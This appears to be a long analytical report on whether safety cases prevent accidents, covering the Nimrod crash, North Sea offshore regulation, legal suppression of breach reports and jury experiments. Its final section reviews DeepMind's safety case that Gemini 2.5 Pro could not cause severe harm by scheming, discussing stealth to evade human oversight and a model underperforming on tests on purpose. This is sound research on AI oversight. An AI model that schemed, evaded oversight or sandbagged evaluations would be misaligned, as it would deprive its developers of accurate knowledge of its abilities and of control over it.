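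The ministry also accepted Haddon-Cave's definition for military aviation, but kept the term "safety case". Yet the Military Aviation Authority's manual still defines a safety case as an argument that "a system is safe". The Authority also acknowledges that, despite good intentions, safety cases are too often stores of evidence with no argument connecting it. At least some of the old habits seem to remain, though a new name might not have ended them.

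The "home-grown" principle probably needs the most care. Haddon-Cave later described the safety case as "entirely outsourced", but the ministry's own team rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable", so an in-house author can be just as complacent as a consultant. The more useful part of the recommendation is the role for mechanics and aircrew, who knew that the couplings leaked.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, by contrast, used the Nimrod in a wider critique of safety cases, and defenders of the method replied.

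### Which cause does the evidence support?

Haddon-Cave found "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism" in the safety case. Of these, only the cynicism could point to legal self-protection, and the best evidence for it is that BAE Systems concealed the open hazards. But it concealed them from its customer, at meetings meant to get the work signed off, so it seems to have been trying to finish the job. Haddon-Cave does not list fear of lawsuits among the causes in his summary or the twelve shortcomings he identified.

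The file would also have made a poor legal defence, because it recorded that BAE Systems had identified a possible fire at the hot duct and had not finished assessing it. The file therefore contained open doubts, one of the six signs of a safety case that could prevent harm, but the people with the power to reject it did not read them properly.

The safety case also did not protect those who wrote it once the Review came out. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised. The ministry agreed in principle to seek repayment of the cost. This is weaker evidence about motive, since people can want protection and fail to get it.

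Haddon-Cave thinks financial pressure and distraction partly explain the project team's failures but don't excuse them. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a ministry under pressure to save money, where the organisation that supported its aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that falling resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The head of the project team told Haddon-Cave that he had at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. A former senior officer said that by 2004 people who wanted promotion had to be "on top of" their budgets, whereas they once had to be on top of airworthiness.

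The sociologist Lee Clarke's idea of "fantasy documents" offers another way to understand the Nimrod safety case. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he uses the term for plans that reassure the public that an organisation can control a danger when it has little idea how to. BP's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, in force when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, fits the description well. It listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, though none live in the Gulf, and named as an expert a scientist who died in 2005. In it, BP also claimed it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Government scientists later estimated that skimming had removed about 3% of the oil that escaped. Other big oil companies had very similar plans from the same contractor, and the regulator had approved them.

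BP's spill plan and the Nimrod safety case both satisfied the people who had to accept them, although both contained errors that an attentive reader would have caught. Clarke's idea fits the spill plan better, because nobody knew how to clean up a spill of that size in deep water. In the Nimrod case, anyone could have found out whether a compartment in the aircraft had a fire extinguisher. An AI developer could fail in either way, by promising control that nobody knows how to achieve or by failing to check facts that its own engineers could have told it.

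The Nimrod is good evidence that a safety case can pass every formal check and still leave a fatal hazard in place. It is much weaker evidence about whether safety cases serve legal defence, because routine compliance, outsourcing and complacency were enough to cause the failure.

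## Do safety cases prevent accidents in the industries that require them?

The loss of one aircraft cannot show how safety cases usually perform. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied them more widely while advising the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people wanted the United States to copy Britain's offshore rules. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she opposed adopting the method.

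### Leveson's critique and Wilkinson's reply

Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, which she thinks affects both their writers and their reviewers. Leveson (2014) restated her case on an engineers' mailing list, in *The Next Accident Awaits*, and added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She prefers prescriptive rules, which tell firms what to do on the basis of past experience. She thinks confirmation bias cannot affect a firm that must follow a set process, because the firm does not choose what to tell the regulator.

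That claim seems too strong. Engineers following a set process can still stop looking once a test gives the result they want. Ladkin (2014), replying on the same list, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft would not suffer from the same bias. But a fixed set of required evidence makes it harder for a firm to leave out evidence that looks bad.

Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge whatever argument a firm makes. She describes a European regulator who accepted firms' probability calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

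Her most disputed claim is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator in the 1990s, reviewed her paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Wilkinson, 2011). He objects that she gives no source for the claim and that North Sea data do not support it. He had a stake in the regime, but he is right about the missing source. A higher accident rate might also only reflect the danger of drilling for oil.

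Leveson points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson replies that the submarines are a poor comparison, because one organisation runs a few similar designs. Offshore platforms are nearly all different and are run by many companies, so a single rulebook is much harder to write for them. Leveson's alternative is also difficult to apply to frontier AI, because it relies on historical precedent and there is little for AI.

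Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that confirmation bias is a danger, and says it is why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on challenging safety cases. Leveson thinks few people could do this well, and doubts that they would do it for a government salary.

Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about what firms want from safety cases. After her paper came out, Leveson heard from government staff, engineers and company lawyers, and concluded that some American companies promoting safety cases hoped to escape strict procedures and save money. Wilkinson answers that the British regime came out of Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha and required more of operators than before. Both accounts could be true, because a safety case adds to a firm's duties where the old rules were weak and may reduce them where it replaces strict ones.

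### What Britain's offshore regulator found

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) evaluated the 1992 offshore regulations while operators were still submitting their first safety cases. The changes its assessors made operators carry out are the most convincing evidence of prevention. By March 1995, HSE had raised 588 concerns that would or might block acceptance of a safety case, and operators had resolved 545 of them. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. A rig owner agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. Another rig owner could not show that the risks on its rig were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

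HSE also estimated the effect on risk, using figures from the safety cases of 13 installations. The operators' calculations implied four deaths a year across the 13 before the planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

That fall in deaths is an estimate, not an observed result, and it came from operators and their contractors, who wanted HSE to accept the safety cases. The estimate also assumed that operators would carry out the work. HSE accepted many early safety cases on the basis of improvements not yet made, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. The physical changes are better evidence, though they don't show how many accidents were prevented.

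HSE hired researchers from Aberdeen University to ask the industry for its views. The 78 managers they interviewed generally said that safety cases had focused attention on the most important risks, although many complained about paperwork. Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. Such confidence is weak evidence of safety, because the people behind the Nimrod's safety case were also confident.

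In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature for HSE on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the safety case regime. Wilkinson quotes Vectra as finding "good support" for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on whether safety culture and communication had improved were mixed, though generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Wilkinson complains that Leveson should have quoted more of this. The complaint is fair, but a review of perceptions cannot establish that accidents fell.

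### The trouble with accident figures

Even a clear fall in accidents after 1992 would be hard to credit to safety cases, because so much else changed after Piper Alpha. In one of the larger changes, the government moved offshore safety regulation to HSE from the Department of Energy, which had also promoted the oil industry. Cullen had found the department's inspections superficial (Steinzor, 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*).

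Operators had also begun improving their platforms before the regulations existed. By November 1991 they had checked the position of 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. Aberdeen's researchers estimated that the industry spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on safety between the disaster and the end of 1995, and attributed only about half of this to the safety case regulations. Of the 21 companies they surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. But that report had recommended safety cases, so some companies may have been preparing for the regulations.

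Later researchers had the same problem with verification, a companion reform that replaced the old system of certifying that installations were fit for use. In an HSE-funded study, they tried to measure its costs and benefits but could not isolate its effect from everything else, so they relied on interviews instead.

The North Sea statistics that Wilkinson cites against Leveson begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations took effect, so they cannot show whether accidents fell when safety cases were introduced. Leveson's claim lacks support, but these figures don't establish the opposite.

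Supporters of the regime often cite the absence of a catastrophe in British waters in the two decades after Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. The Sea Gem platform collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people, and Piper Alpha burned 23 years later. If a disaster strikes at random about once every 23 years and safety cases make no difference, the chance of getting through the 18 years from 1993 to 2010 without one is (22/23)^18, or about 45%. It would take almost 70 years without a disaster to bring that chance below 5%.

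Ordinary injuries, such as a worker slipping on an oily deck, are common enough to count, but they are weak evidence of whether the operator can prevent an explosion. Steinzor gives injury figures from a drilling contractors' association for the three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Companies report them voluntarily and nobody audits them. The table combines the three years.

| 2007–2009 | US waters | European waters |
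|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| All recorded injuries and deaths, per million hours | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Injuries that kept someone off work, per million hours | 1.0 | 1.6 |

American crews had more deaths and more recorded injuries overall, but fewer injuries that kept someone off work. The American system looked safer by that last measure in each of the three years before its worst oil spill.

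This is also a problem for the official case for the regulations. HSE's economists expected benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, against costs of roughly £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion. Only £1.1 billion of the expected benefits came from a lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from fewer ordinary accidents, so the forecast could have come true without safety cases preventing another Piper Alpha.

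Leaks of oil and gas are probably a better guide, because they can lead directly to a fire or explosion and are more frequent than disasters. In 2010 HSE reported that major and significant leaks had risen from 61 to 85 in a year. Steve Walker, the head of its offshore division, called them a "key indicator" of how well the industry was managing its potential for major accidents, according to Hazards, a workplace safety magazine. Part of a one-year rise could be chance, and the figures don't show how many leaks there would have been without safety cases. They do show that the regime had not brought steady improvement.

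HSE's inspections of 100 offshore installations, which it reported on in 2007, had more worrying results. According to Steinzor, inspectors rated the physical condition of more than half the installations as poor. They also tested the ventilation systems meant to seal a crew's refuge against smoke and gas, and the systems failed to some degree in 64% of the tests.

The inspectors also found that managers relied too heavily on risk assessments to compensate for deteriorating equipment. Critics of safety cases fear something similar, because a manager can write an assessment much faster than a crew can repair a platform. HSE traced the neglect to low oil prices and job cuts in the 1990s and did not blame lawsuits. But the safety cases did not stop the neglect, and inspectors discovered it by visiting platforms and testing equipment.

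### How little anyone has tested

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) concludes that evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three researchers work at the University of York, which helped develop modern safety cases, so they had little reason to understate the evidence.

The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, used interviews and earlier literature to identify seven claims that people make for these arguments. Supporters say, for example, that the arguments organise information better, offer an efficient route to certification and give firms a "practical, robust way to establish due diligence". A firm would want to prove due diligence in court. None of the seven is a direct claim that accidents become rarer.

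Habli and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. Writing a safety case takes money and attention away from other safety work, so it could do some good and still be a poor choice.

A proposed study would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the records that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would first check whether each approach helped engineers understand how the software could contribute to an accident. They would then count safety incidents caused by the software over five years of operation. The study's proposers suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a conventional braking system but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases would help most with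 unfamiliar technology, which would be encouraging for AI. But this is still a hypothesis, and the proposers are unsure whether industry would pay to test it.

Interviews with people who use safety cases give a more favourable picture, but have the same limits as HSE's surveys. The nine practitioners and experts interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems? (2018)* found structured arguments useful for explaining safety issues to colleagues in other fields, but complained of poor software tools and too few experienced people.

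Some researchers hope to measure the strength of an argument by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and calculating how much confidence the conclusion deserves. A developer could then set a minimum score for release. Graydon and Holloway's report for NASA (2016) examined these proposals and showed that they can produce implausible results. The inventors had mostly supported the methods with worked examples and had not tested them on real decisions. For now, such a score cannot replace review by someone who knows the system and is willing to disagree.

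### Would safety cases survive a weaker regulator?

Steinzor thinks safety cases would not work in the American offshore industry. She points out that the American regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 installations and was unlikely to get the money for many more. Leveson says Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) gives one inspector for every three installations. On either figure, each British inspector had far fewer installations to cover than an American one. Leveson expected an American version to deteriorate into inadequate oversight.

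British offshore safety cases are confidential, so academics and campaign groups cannot easily make up for a weak regulator by checking the arguments themselves. Even Britain's regulator, HSE, relaxed its rules in 2005. It required operators to review a safety case every five years instead of every three, and no longer required them to resubmit it routinely for approval.

Steinzor also asks why BP, which had long operated under the British system, did not bring better safety habits to the Gulf of Mexico. In HSE's evaluation, 15 of the 16 oil companies surveyed had said that the regulations benefited their overseas operations. BP's record suggests that such benefits can be small where no regulator insists on them. But BP is only one company, and British rules did not apply to its American wells.

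She proposes liability, through prominent lawsuits and criminal charges. This might persuade executives to pay for maintenance, but it could also persuade them to pay for better records, depending on what a court can see.

*The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry* (Ali, 2019) is the closest thing to a controlled test of safety cases without a regulator. It studied a drilling company in a Middle Eastern country that recommends safety cases but does not require them, and compared incidents on six of the company's land rigs in the two years before and after each received a safety case. The rigs had four major accidents before and four after. Other incidents rose from 28 to 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

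The sample is very small. If safety cases had halved the number of major accidents, there would have been two instead of four, and Ali could not have told that apart from luck either. Reporting may also have become more honest over the period. The study included no rigs with a regulator, so it cannot show that a regulator would have made the difference.

Ali's survey of the company's rig supervisors is more informative because it shows how the safety cases were used. Of the 41 who answered the question, 26 had not read their own rig's safety case in full. Most thought there were gaps between what it required and what crews did. Yet 35 of 42 said the industry still needed safety cases. One who disagreed believed that managers supported safety cases only to get staff to sign for safety-critical tasks, so that managers could "point fingers later" if something went wrong.

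## Does fear of lawsuits make safety records less candid?

The rig supervisor who expected managers to "point fingers later" saw that a safety record can become evidence of who was at fault. People who expect this have a reason to be careful about what they write. The best direct evidence that they are careful comes from companies that have been hacked. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a breach. They then sent their findings to the interviewees for correction.

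### How lawyers took charge of investigations

After hackers breach its systems, an American company often calls a lawyer first. The lawyer hires the investigators, because courts can extend legal privilege to a consultant who is helping a lawyer. But the investigation also has to find out how the hackers got in, and privilege does not cover that practical purpose.

A case involving the bank Capital One showed how easily the protection can be lost. In 2019 a data breach exposed the personal data of 100 million of its customers. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which sent its report to the lawyers first. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give that report to the people suing it, because the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The court also noted that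 Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and that it had passed the report to technical staff and managers.

So a company that shares a report with the engineers who could use it makes the report easier for an opponent to obtain. Schwarcz and colleagues found that many lawyers reacted to the ruling by restricting who could see the findings and by hiring investigators who had never worked for the client. They often told the investigators not to write a report. About half of the 23 lawyers asked about this did so as standard practice, and none always encouraged a final report.

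Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days over whether a report could call a particular server vulnerable. Recommendations worry lawyers most. If investigators list nine fixes and the client makes only three, a later attack may succeed because one of the other six was not made, and the list will be evidence that the client knew what to do.

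*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of the scale, though its figures are individual guesses. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and that in at least 75% of cases they now do not. One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time. The two papers share three authors and appear to use the same 69 interviews, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Woods and colleagues ran an online workshop and dropped one of their 12 claims about cyber insurance after practitioners objected. But the lawyers indicated that they would not join a workshop, so the researchers checked the findings about legal advice by email.

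The advice has not changed much since. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) tells clients to pay investigators from the legal budget and to keep repairs out of their official task. It warns that sending a report to technical teams weakens the claim to privilege. Debevoise concedes that clients face a "Catch-22", because it is good security practice to use investigators who already know the company's systems.

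Debevoise also suggests running separate investigations for the lawyers and the business, which would in principle give the engineers a frank report. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed did this to protect privilege, mainly because they thought it cost too much.

### What companies fail to learn

Without a written report, a company's technical staff have little to check their progress against a year later. Investigators said that IT directors also lose a way to get money from their superiors, who may listen to an outside expert's written advice. Some findings are too detailed to pass on orally, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, an example one investigator gave.

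Insurers almost never receive written findings, so they struggle to learn which defences work. One regulator asks only "half-heartedly" whether a report exists, because there usually isn't one.

Lawyers are more willing to commission a report when the company's security was good. The worst failures therefore tend to be the least documented, and anyone who studied only the existing reports would think companies were more secure than they are.

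Most of the lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough, though a sizeable minority disagreed. Woods and colleagues present the effects on security as opinions, partly because each profession had an interest in not blaming itself. They did not measure whether companies without reports took longer to contain attacks or suffered more of them. The evidence that lawyers suppress written reports is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this leads to further breaches.

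Companies may also fear lawsuits more than the risk justifies. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some specialist law firms stress the risk because doing so keeps them in charge of investigations. A company can therefore end up with a poor record because of its lawyers' business model, even if its managers would have preferred a full report.

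### Records from before an attack

A developer writes a safety case before an accident, so the closest equivalents in cybersecurity are audits and practice break-ins. Courts rarely treat these as privileged, so an opponent could use the documents in a later lawsuit. Most interviewees still thought this danger was more theoretical than real, and far outweighed by the benefits of preventing attacks. One lawyer reasoned that a company is very unlikely to suffer an attack whose cause an earlier assessment had identified.

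Fear of lawsuits does make the wording of safety records less candid. Several lawyers said they tried to prevent assessments that made a client look bad, such as ones that marked weaknesses in red. After one terrible test result, a lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. A minority also worried that clients would avoid thorough testing.

The earlier worked example, in which a hypothetical developer has an expected liability of $60 million a year, shows why timing matters so much. Suppose that writing down a weakness would raise the chance of a negligence finding from 60% to 80%, but would also prompt repairs that cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1.5%. Expected liability would stay at $60 million (1.5% × 80% × $5 billion). If the repairs cut the chance of an accident any further, writing down the weakness would reduce the developer's expected liability.

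After the accident, the same candour is very expensive. Expected liability is now $3 billion, and a frank report that raises the chance of a negligence finding to 80% adds another $1 billion. Even if the report's lessons halved the chance of future accidents, they would save only about $30 million a year. A developer thinking only of liability would therefore tell its investigators not to put their findings in writing.

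### What jurors punish

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a fire severely burned people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The company had calculated the cost of preventing such fires, but had got the answer badly wrong. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) estimates that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car and brought safety benefits worth $77. We therefore cannot tell from the verdict whether jurors objected to the calculation itself or to a bad decision.

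To separate the two, Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of an invented case. In the main versions, a car company chose not to spend $40 million on an electrical system change that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with 206 people.

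| What the company did before the accident | Share who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Made one, valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Made one, using the government's value of $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer made one, but the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
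| Made one, and explained how such analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

A company that valued lives more highly therefore received a larger punishment. Viscusi suspects that jurors started from the company's own figure and thought the penalty had to exceed it. A good explanation brought the median award back to $1 million, so a written analysis did not necessarily lead to a larger award. Even when the company had made no analysis, 85% of participants wanted to punish it.

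In his reply to Viscusi, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the results but argued that such experiments can show that a bias exists, not how large it is in real trials. The participants answered alone, for instance, while real jurors discuss a case together. MacCoun also thinks some participants may have been objecting morally to trading lives for money, rather than making a mistake.

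In every version, the company left the danger in place until after the accident. Viscusi did not test how jurors would treat a company that wrote down a danger and then fixed it. His results are evidence that people punish a documented decision to accept a risk, but they provide little evidence about candour in general.

Viscusi also fears that car companies have stopped making such analyses. He found none in the published material on a later scandal over General Motors' faulty ignition switches, but that is weak evidence because a company can make an analysis without publishing it.

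### Less writing or more?

A safety case documents a decision to accept a risk, which is what Viscusi's participants punished. If a developer states that it will tolerate a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths, an opposing lawyer can read that figure to a jury. Writing "the risk is low" is legally safer but much less useful to a reviewer. A list of safeguards that the developer considered and rejected is as awkward in court as a recorded doubt.

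Fear of looking careless, by contrast, encourages fuller reports. Some breach lawyers ordered full reports for heavily regulated clients, to show officials that the company had taken the incident seriously. One thought a judge would see a missing report as an obvious attempt to hide information. A state insurance regulator could usually get what it asked for, because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence.

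After an accident, when a lawsuit is likely and nobody with power over the company insists on a report, the company probably fears legal discovery more than looking careless. The reverse is probably true before an accident, especially if a regulator or customer expects a document. Developers also have reason to describe at length the tests they ran and to say little about the faults they left unfixed.

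Both fears can shape the same safety case. A developer that has to file one will probably produce a long document with plenty of procedure and few stated doubts. An outsider could then learn almost nothing about the document's candour from its length.

### What aviation offers in exchange for candour

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident in the same place. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* traces America's national reporting system to the discovery of that earlier near miss.

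The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect safety reports itself, but received none in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have instead reported to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The FAA gives them limited immunity in return, but not for crimes, deliberate unsafe acts or accidents, so the protection mostly covers near misses. NASA has collected more than 1.4 million reports and issued over 6,000 safety alerts, and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

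Denmark went further in 2001 by making reporting compulsory, banning the authorities from disclosing reports and promising not to prosecute people on the basis of what they reported. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper by Danish officials for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says that flight safety reports rose by more than 75% and that the authorities received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Many concerned situations that could have put two aircraft on the same runway, and officials acted on these. But reporting became compulsory at the same time as the protections were introduced, so the increase cannot be credited to the protections alone.

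Reports from Dutch air traffic controllers fell by half after three controllers were prosecuted in 2000 over an incident at Amsterdam's airport, according to FlightGlobal. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen describe a wider pattern in which reports increase sharply when a system becomes confidential, and drop or stop when a court threatens to expose the people who made them.

More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. FlightGlobal covered a European study that found air traffic safety had improved in every respect except reporting. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. Aviation provides good evidence that protection encourages people to share information, but much less evidence of how many lives it saves. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that people also have to believe somebody will act on their reports.

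These systems protect the person who reports but leave the airline answerable for accidents. An equivalent for AI would protect an engineer who told an outside body that her team had skipped a test, but it would not make her employer's safety case secret. Reporting within the company would probably work less well, because NASA finds that worries about liability can distort an airline's internal reporting system even when staff have some immunity.

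Proposals to protect a company's own records carry more risk. Viscusi would let a company use a sound risk analysis in its defence but bar the victim from introducing it. Applied to safety cases, this would mean that only the developer could introduce the document in court. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect only records made after a breach, and would require companies to disclose specified evidence in exchange. Their proposal seems better, since they found little sign in their interviews that companies need protection to do preventive work.

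### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The breach interviews are most relevant to what an AI developer writes after something goes wrong, such as an incident review or a revised safety case. Even there, the effect could be weaker, because the lawyers most opposed to written reports worked for firms that handle many small breaches for insurers. A leading AI developer would be more likely to hire one of the bigger firms, whose lawyers decided case by case. The interviews also describe American practice, and Woods and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that lawyers play a smaller part elsewhere.

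The reassuring finding about preventive documents may apply less well to AI. A company that improves its security protects its own business, which is largely why interviewees thought the effort worthwhile. If an AI model helps someone attack a water supply, most of the harm falls on strangers, so a candid document benefits the developer less but carries the same legal risk.

A security audit may also have nothing to do with the breach that eventually happens, whereas a safety case is about the disaster the developer is trying to rule out. If that disaster occurs, the safety case will almost certainly be relevant in court.

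The jury experiments need the most caution when applied to AI safety cases, because these usually argue that a risk is small and don't put a monetary value on lives. The nearest parallel would be a note that a safeguard would cost too much or delay a release. A developer's lawyers would want to remove that note, even though a reviewer would badly need it to decide whether the model was safe enough.

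## What do published frontier AI safety cases establish?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a detailed argument about the danger from particular models, and outsiders have reviewed both. Neither document closely resembles one written mainly out of fear of lawsuits, which would probably describe a lot of procedure and state few doubts, although both have other weaknesses.

### DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

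DeepMind's safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals. This is an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template. They don't try to prove that the model has no such goals, which would be much harder.

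The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm inside the company that developed it. Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed, at the level of the most skilled people. Situational awareness is the model's knowledge of what it is and how its developer is using it. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

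Phuong and colleagues tested the second premise with five stealth tasks and eleven situational awareness tasks. None of the frontier models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed a worrying level of either ability. They concluded that a model with such results is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

The second premise holds if the model lacks either ability, so a reader can accept it despite some doubt about each set of tests. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 90% sure that it lacks the awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. They may not be independent, since a model that underperformed on purpose could fail both sets of tasks.

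The first premise has no such backup. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could cause severe harm without having both abilities, the case does not address that possibility, and better test results would not help.

### How the outside review worked

In April 2026 six reviewers, including Barrett and Bloomfield, published a critique of the DeepMind case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

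The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that requires a safety case to leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing the others. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each, examined every step for reasons it might fail, and criticised each other's work. The team also independently worked out how the model might cause harm, to check whether DeepMind had missed anything.

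They then wrote three "counter-cases". A counter-case is a full argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case does not justify using the system, whereas a defeater targets one step. In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities. In the second, they criticised DeepMind for relying on human oversight it had not described. In the third, they argued that DeepMind had examined only the product, while industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation and its working methods.

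The DeepMind counter-cases resemble the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose. Feakins and colleagues object to that proposal because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But the DeepMind counter-cases were useful, so the objection seems to be more about the term's history than the practice.

Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, which they describe as a powerful way to counter confirmation bias. Their favourable view of Assurance 2.0 warrants some caution, because Robin Bloomfield helped develop it. They do admit that one part of the exercise, a formal weighing of the evidence, produced results that were "not directly useful".

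### What the reviewers found

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. A separate DeepMind paper described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Without a threshold like this, nobody can say which accidents would prove the case wrong.

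The setting was also unclear, because the "internal deployment" the case covers could mean use within DeepMind or across the whole of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android, so a mistake in a company-wide deployment could affect billions of people.

Barrett and colleagues found the first premise weakly supported. DeepMind cited expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, but the works it cited show at most that such awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. DeepMind also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples, only a short paragraph about how well companies have supervised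 their employees. They regard this as an intuitive analogy.

They offer two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to be stealthy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

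CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur trying to avoid detection would succeed. But DeepMind claimed that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, and at CrowdStrike it did not. DeepMind could repair the argument by limiting it to settings where no single change can do so much damage, but it would then have to describe those settings.

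The reviewers were less critical of the tests. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached a similar view on situational awareness. They noted that the five stealth tasks overlap, so they provide less evidence than five independent tasks would. They also wanted proof that the model had not underperformed on purpose, which perhaps no developer can currently provide.

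DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. Barrett and colleagues point out that the company's engineers would be trying during that time to improve several of the abilities that DeepMind argues the model lacks. Planning and awareness of context make a model more useful as well as more dangerous. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say which observations would invalidate the case.

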